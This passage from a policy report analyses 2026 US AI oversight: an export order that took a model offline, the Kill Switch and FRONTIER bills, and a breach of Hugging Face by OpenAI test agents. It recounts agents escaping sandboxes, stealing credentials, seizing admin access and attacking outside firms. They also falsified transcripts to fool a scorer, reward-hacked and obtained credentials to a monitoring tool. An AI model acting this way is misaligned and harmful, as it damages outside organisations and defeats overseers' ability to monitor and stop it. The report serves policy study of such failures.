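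Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a license for Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its new model GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, the administration approved a broad release. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. A September 9 coalition letter, published by ARI (2026), urged the president to release it.

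During those 12 days, the process worked much like a license for OpenAI, which had a finished model it wanted to release and waited for officials to agree. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. The June 30 terms put Anthropic in a similar position for its future models, because it had promised to work with the government on them and the government could reimpose the controls.

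The comparison with a license fails because a licensed company knows which standard it has met and can usually challenge a decision to revoke the license. Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with government testers before the launch, and a person close to the company said that it had received approval to deploy, but the order came less than four days after the launch. Stamos contrasted the order with the grounding of an aircraft, where Boeing would know which rule it had broken and what it had to fix. The administration's system has the veto that Carpenter and Ezell consider essential to approval regulation, but it lacks compulsory testing and a public standard. The veto also depends on companies not challenging it, since a lawsuit might show that the government has no such power over a hosted model. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous releases. He wanted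 Congress to create it with safeguards against arbitrary use. The AI Kill Switch Act later cited the episode.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, works differently. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

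The monitoring would cover training as well as deployment, so unlike a deployment license, it could identify a dangerous model before the developer is ready to release it. But the accord does not require developers to get permission for a release, and it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Because it is a system of audits, it is weak evidence that the administration is licensing models.

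The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met officials. By December 31, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors, and announce a plan for their technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment for directors is softer: their committees "will aim" to meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on December 31, release several models over the following year without a completed audit, and still keep its promise.

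## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test

In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving a government order. The next month, OpenAI could stop some of its own models without an order, because it held their weights and controlled the servers. But it took OpenAI nine days to realize that the models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time, and a deployment license would not have applied to the test.

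### The models and the test

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had carried out the breach. A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the prototype was about as large as Sol, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The prototype, which only a few employees used, did most of the damage.

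The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it tested them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It ran thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model working on one task, in sandboxes (isolated environments with no direct internet access).

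No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among these 198.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents got around the sandbox's restrictions and reached the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. OpenAI first reported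 that the models were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The breach lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reported roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also got into accounts on four other services.

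### Who noticed, and what ended it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring software, a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had also contacted law enforcement, though it did not yet know whose agents had broken in. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

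Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. Restrictions on hosted models therefore hindered Hugging Face's investigation but not the attack, because OpenAI was running the attacking models with its filters off.

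The attack was already slowing on July 12, although OpenAI had not shut anything down by then. Wijk and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators.

On July 17, OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked it whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems, and the staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

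OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Around May 26, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, an alert led security staff to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it without the flaws they knew about, and let hacking tests resume on July 7. By July 8, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling incidents had not yet understood how significant the agents' messages were.

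Turning everything off took another ten days. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family. On July 25, it stopped training and inference for the prototype and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down one more version it had since found. It moved the weights to restricted storage and encrypted them instead of deleting them.

### Detection time

A kill switch cannot help until somebody knows to use it. According to the technical report's timeline, a Hugging Face server first gave private data to an agent at 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11. The alert that led to the shutdown came more than 199 hours later, at 12:03 p.m. on July 19, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after that. An instant switch would have eliminated only that last delay, less than 3% of the total time. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack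 there was already over.

Stopping the test on June 27, two weeks before the breach, would have prevented or at least delayed it. Detection worked, but people misjudged what they had found. Under OpenAI's new procedure, software reads the models' written reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

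This means staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. More research will be interrupted as a result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company has already studied this attack in detail, and an unfamiliar one would be harder to catch.

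Agents can also attack the controls. On July 19, the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool and administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. An agent with that access might be able to suppress an alert or interfere with a shutdown, so a kill switch has to run on systems that the agents cannot reach.

A deployment license would not have covered the research prototype, because OpenAI did not plan to deploy it. GPT-5.6 had received something close to a license three days before the breach, but customers were to get the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI later found that its product's standard software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that holds more generally, licensing officials would judge a model in its safest form, while the developer's staff test it in a much more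 dangerous one.

California's SB 1047 would have taken effect earlier but might not have changed much. OpenAI could already shut down its models, and the bill's ban on unreasonably risky use exempted reasonable evaluation. The bill's requirement to prevent unsafe changes to a model would not have helped either, because nobody outside OpenAI had modified these models. The AI Kill Switch Act might have required OpenAI to report the breach, depending on how that bill defines an incident.

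### Anthropic, Meta and the UK's testers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies' machines, in environments provided by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

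Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real and kept going. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

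The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so at least 12 weeks passed before Anthropic found out. The company stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the review. By then a shutdown could prevent further incidents but could not interrupt those the review found. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), explains that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked the company's evaluations, and that the company generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation records afterwards. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

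Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), and Irregular attributed the incident to the same problem that Anthropic had reported. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that Meta had released the model, Muse Spark 1.1, in July. The model also changed the victim's internal systems, according to a source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

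Meta had not said publicly when it detected the breach. In a letter of August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for a time-stamped account, including whether anyone at Meta had been watching the test as it ran. She also called for federal rules on testing, disclosure and containment. The FRONTIER Act also addresses containment.

The UK's AI Security Institute responded fastest after discovering an incident. In its tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organizations, and one invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, ABC News reported, but the agents' activity had already been "sustained" by then.

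### Did the models have aims of their own?

A much less alarming reading of these events is that the models' instructions and training led them to hack. OpenAI had told them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", turned off the filters and given them some tasks that were probably impossible. The models hacked to get a passing score, which is what their training had rewarded. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. When the company reviewed the training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking into off-limits parts of their environment, and that such probing had become more common as training went on.

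An experiment at Anthropic supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with flaws that let it cheat. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. A model therefore does not need long-term ambitions to do what OpenAI's agents did.

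Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Their written reasoning about this concerned fooling the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators focused mostly on one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they reported no important removals beyond those they noted.

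In July, Anthropic saw "no evidence" that a model in its own incidents had pursued a goal of its own, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, because they seemed to explain away signs that their targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults don't amount to having an independent goal, but a model that keeps attacking after recognizing that its target is a real company is not simply following instructions.

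The incidents are therefore weak evidence for METR's concern about agents pursuing goals nobody gave them, but much stronger evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whether the agents were pursuing power or a better test score. The harm was limited, and Hugging Face contained it. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and at least two of the organizations that Claude broke into did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

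## The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the companies behind the largest commercial AI systems to keep a working means of shutting them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the companies to use it.

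In its announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presented the bill as a response to both the breach and the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Under the bill's definitions, though, the secretary probably could not have issued an order in either case.

### Which companies need a switch

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to third parties through a hosted service, an API or something similar, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

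A model that only the developer's staff use would not be covered, however capable it was.

The computing test is probably easier to meet than the similar one in California's SB 1047, which counted only training. H.R. 9917 counts the computing power used to "develop" a system, which might include experiments and synthetic data. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing in 2024 as on the final training runs of its released models, so a model with a $20 million final run might meet the test. The bill does not specify which date's cloud prices the secretary should use. If current prices apply, systems would lose coverage as computing gets cheaper, as they would have under SB 1047.

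The revenue test creates a bigger gap. Read literally, it would exempt every new model in the year of its release. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached users in mid-2026, so neither had earned anything in 2025. By the time a model has earned enough to be covered, its developer may have replaced it. A court might avoid this result by treating all of a company's models as one technology.

The bill's coverage depends on who operates a system, regardless of who trained it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, pointed out that the bill is broader than the state safety laws in that it also covers companies whose products incorporate a frontier model. She still expected the model developers to do the technical work, because their customers cannot access the models' internals to build a switch. She also thought few companies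 would meet the revenue test.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could change much of this. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems. It would have to weigh the cost to small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance hacking or weapons capabilities, and how developers make their weights available. CISA could close the revenue gap in its first update or leave it open.

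### What the switch has to do

CISA would also have 90 days to issue rules about the switch itself. Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would have to consider requiring the graded measures that O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections, such as throttling, disabling a capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version, but the final rules could leave these out.

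Companies with hosted models can already do most of this, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5 in June. Suspending a pattern of use is harder and could be more valuable. If Anthropic had been able to block the Amazon researchers' technique immediately instead of after 18 days, it might not have had to disconnect everyone.

The bill does not require anyone to test a switch before an emergency. CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, but its inspectors would not have to check compliance until a company reported that it had carried out an order. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect is excused if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a software bug made a switch fail in an emergency, the company could apparently avoid a penalty by fixing the bug in that time.

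### When the secretary could give an order

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
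- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives examples, including disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

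Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the secretary could sometimes act early, for example when a model in public use hides its actions from a monitor. But some incident must already have happened. Suppose researchers discover that a popular chatbot will help almost anyone design a pathogen. Unless the model has also misbehaved in one of the other ways, the secretary would have to wait until it had contributed to 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

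Some supporters describe the power as broader than it is. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But a credible risk would not be enough for an emergency order. The bill mentions credible risk only in describing the graded measures that CISA might require companies to be able to take.

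Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's logs, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress.

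Because the weights survive, the company can restore the service if the order was a mistake, but somebody could also still steal them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore be offline for a week before it got an answer. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

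Violations of the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from a system would make about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. A company earning tens of billions a year might be able to bear the maximum of $7.3 billion, but the secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would allow fines for failing to build a switch, even if nothing had gone wrong.

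### Was the Hugging Face breach outside a test?

The July breach resembles the bill's loss-of-control scenario because OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal the company had not intended. Whether it would qualify depends on whether it counts as happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. It had started them as part of an evaluation and given them test tasks, and it would have scored the results. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". On this reading, all of the agents' actions would be exempt, including breaking into another company's servers.

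The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires it to take place "in a controlled environment". Agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could argue that such testing doesn't need a controlled environment.

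The second reading better fits the exemption's likely purpose, which is to let companies provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without reporting every instance, since a break-in at another company is nothing like a laboratory test. The first reading still has good support in the text, and a company facing daily fines would use it. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece against the bill, asserts that the exemption excludes the incidents that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also drew attention to this wording.

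The draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, the last day of the breach, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible and before either company had announced anything. This timing may explain the gap, since the sponsors were presumably thinking of tests that stay inside the laboratory.

An amendment could limit the exemption to behavior that stays within the test environment. CISA probably could not fix the problem by itself, because the bill's text lets it redefine only the covered companies and systems. Roll Call reported instead that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers.

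The bill also covered only systems offered to third parties, so it would not have applied to the research prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never meant to release. Even on a favorable reading of the other tests, the secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop only GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

A required report would also have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. A company does not have to report an incident it has failed to recognize, so the alert that OpenAI's staff misjudged on June 27 would not have started the reporting period. Even if it had, the report would not have been due until July 12, the second day of the breach.

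In a television interview on August 6, Lieu cited the hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill before the end of the year. His office published the interview as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By the time of the interview, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, which also happened during tests, so the same exemption might apply.

### Would the bill have replaced the Fable 5 order?

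The June export order is a better argument for a dedicated law. Lieu (2026) wrote in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", without defined thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Under H.R. 9917, Anthropic would have received a proportionate order, with a right to ask for reconsideration and a clear route to court, and officials would not have needed to treat foreign users as the problem.

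On the public facts, no covered incident had occurred. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do work that its filters were supposed to block. Nobody had reported deaths or losses near the scale the bill requires, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. The secretary could have argued that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, but then every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. Amazon's work would also probably have counted as structured testing.

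The sponsors' announcement listed models with "insufficient guardrails" among the problems the bill addresses, but weak guardrails are not one of the four kinds of incident. The bill would not have allowed the June order, which may please people who think the order was a mistake. Those who think the government was right have reason to want a power to act on evidence of danger before an incident.

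The bill also would not limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls. If a model alarmed officials but no covered incident had occurred, they could try sending another letter like the one to Anthropic.

### Open-weight models

In the August interview, Lieu said that the bill as currently written would not affect open-weight models, though they might later "be part of the alert system". He called them a difficult problem because a company can't fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed.

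The definitions mostly support his view. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing for a model and publishes the weights for free. A download is probably not similar enough to an API or a hosted service to count, and the developer earns no revenue from the model anyway. Someone who then modifies a copy and runs it on a rented server does not meet the revenue test either. If the copy starts attacking other computers, the secretary has nobody to send an order to under this law.

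The result changes if a large cloud company offers the same model to its customers and earns $600 million a year from it. Because it operates the system, provides it to third parties and passes the revenue test, it would need a switch for its own service, even if the model came from a developer abroad. So the bill could cover a big commercial service that runs on open weights, but not the copies on other people's machines.

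The bill would require a developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to it to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". It does not limit this duty to copies the developer controls. SB 1047 had a similar defect until California's legislators limited its shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Lieu's statement suggests that he intends the same limit, so adding those words should be uncontroversial.

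CISA must consider how developers make weights available. It might extend the bill to developers of open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights, or exempt them because no switch would work. Extending the bill would at most bring more reports and better control of hosted versions.

A person who stole a copy of a model's weights would also not trigger the reporting duty, though a model that gained unauthorized access to its own weights could.

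Lieu compares the switch to the feature that lets an owner erase a stolen iPhone remotely. Remote erasure works because the phone connects to Apple's servers, whereas a downloaded model has no connection to its developer. Lieu also sought to reassure the industry that the bill would not slow model development, saying its controls would apply "after you complete your model". The bill therefore offers little protection against harm during training or internal use.

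### The switch as a weak point

CyberScoop's opinion piece compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted calls and data but gave the government built-in access to them. In 1994, researchers found a serious flaw that could let unauthorized people exploit that access. The piece argues that a compulsory kill switch would likewise be a deliberate vulnerability, which attackers would try to use and defenders would often fail to protect. It concedes that a kill switch endangers the availability of a service rather than the secrecy of messages, as the Clipper Chip did.

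The comparison is weaker for a switch that hosted services already have, as is Andreessen Horowitz's similar objection to SB 1047. H.R. 9917 would also have the company carry out the secretary's order through its own controls, so the government would not get direct access to anyone's systems.

The bill could still make things worse if companies complied by building one control that stopped everything at once. A hostile government could then cause an enormous outage by stealing a few employees' credentials. AI agents that had obtained credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, might also interfere with the control. The bill does not require companies to protect the switch, although CISA's voluntary standards could recommend doing so. Adding a security requirement would be a better response to these risks than leaving models without a reliable way to turn them off.

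Other critics doubt that a switch would work at all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI attacking the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. Semafor noted that advanced models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people had already caught models trying all three. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited similar behavior in controlled tests as a reason to pass the bill.

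The bill treats a model's resistance to shutdown as a covered incident, but that only allows the secretary to order a shutdown, which the company would already have tried. The company would need another method, such as cutting the power, and the bill does not expressly require a switch that the model cannot interfere with.

The Washington Examiner piece calls instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The CyberScoop piece proposes requiring red-teaming and stronger security, and setting clearer rules on liability. Most of these measures would take effect earlier than a kill switch, and all are compatible with one.

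### Services that people depend on

CyberScoop's piece also warns that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a shutdown could cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. Lieu answers that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

The text is less strict than that. An order must be proportionate, but the secretary would not have to try a milder measure first. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill does not expressly repeat that duty for the secretary's emergency orders, where it would matter most. Moving customers to a backup would reduce the damage, but the security expert Alex Stamos thinks most companies have no tested backup.

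Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, expects customers to welcome the switch. He argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will sell to more demanding markets, much as brakes let cars go fast. CyberScoop's piece predicts the opposite abroad, where governments would be unlikely to want American agents that someone could turn off remotely.

Bhargava told TechTarget that some companies were already asking AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts. This only partly supports Beall's argument, because these customers want to be able to stop an AI system that misbehaves inside their own business, and they may feel differently about one that an official in Washington can stop.

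### A vague trigger and the power to pull it

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what the switches would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is definite about who would use the power, but much less so about when.

The bill does not define a "high-stakes context" or explain how anyone would establish a model's "intention". Suppose a coding agent fails a task and hides the failure from its monitoring software by writing a false log entry. This appears to be a covered incident, even if the task was trivial. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report thousands of such cases, and CISA could miss the serious ones among them. Each case would also give the secretary legal grounds for an order, limited only by the requirement that the order be proportionate.

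The vague trigger therefore makes abuse easier. The conservative site Townhall ran Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, under a headline claiming that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates it, since the secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred and answer to Congress and a court. But before an order takes effect, the secretary need only make that finding and consult two other members of the same administration. Some people suspected that the June order was political revenge, and this procedure would not remove that suspicion. A narrower definition of concealment and a deadline for the court would help.

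Lieu's reply on procedure is persuasive up to a point. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote, and the Fable 5 episode supports him. At a December 1 event, he argued that Congress should set broad AI standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements might soon need revision, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). This is a good argument for letting CISA adjust a computing threshold, but a less convincing one for a power to take a company's main product offline.

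Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would avoid the problem by letting developers decide when to use the switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the dangers first, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause more delay.

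The events of the summer do not settle who should hold the power to shut a model down. OpenAI had a switch but did not use it because its staff misunderstood the alerts, and an official who knew less than they did could not have helped. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 because the government insisted, and most of the public evidence suggests that the government was wrong. Neither company knowingly let its model go on causing serious harm, the situation that would most clearly justify a government power. Still, a company that loses money for every hour its service is down has a reason to delay a shutdown, so it seems sensible to keep the government power in reserve, with stricter conditions for using it.

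Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. The result shows support for the switch itself, which Kennedy's bill would also require, but not how many voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

### Status in December 2026

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu had said on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

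The bill's prospects in the Senate looked poor. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame-duck session. He saw "no appetite" for action among his Republican colleagues, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). When the Associated Press canvassed Congress in mid-September, members of both parties expected no legislation to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

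The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position to do that because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. He expects Democratic control of the House to bring more hearings and votes on AI. He also plans to release a separate bill before the end of 2026 that would set federal standards for safety, testing and disclosure and let states strengthen them.

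## The FRONTIER Act and proposals for a federal power to block a release

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could shut a model down only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which other members of the House introduced on the same day, July 23, 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a serious risk before an incident. The secretary could stop a model's release, its training, or a company's internal use of it. The bill does not create a deployment license, so a developer could release a model without permission unless the secretary intervened.

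### From the June draft to the November update

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. The draft was 269 pages long, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its rules for frontier models and its provisions on workforce development, AI literacy and international standards. The draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years.

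The draft lost some potential supporters because of this preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

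Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption. It also pointed out that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, although the June draft had included protections for them. Employees may be the only people who know that a company is running a dangerous model internally. The bill would let anyone confidentially report certain safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but officials would not have to review reports from the public. The bill also would not stop a company from firing an employee who sent a report.

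Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI announced that its models had breached Hugging Face. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, asked in August for new language on containment and for a September markup, a session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The bill as introduced has no rule on how to isolate a model during a test. Because OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a containment rule would address the July breach more directly than the original text does, but it would help only if regulators could specify a better sandbox than OpenAI's.

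LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on July 23. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Who the bill covers

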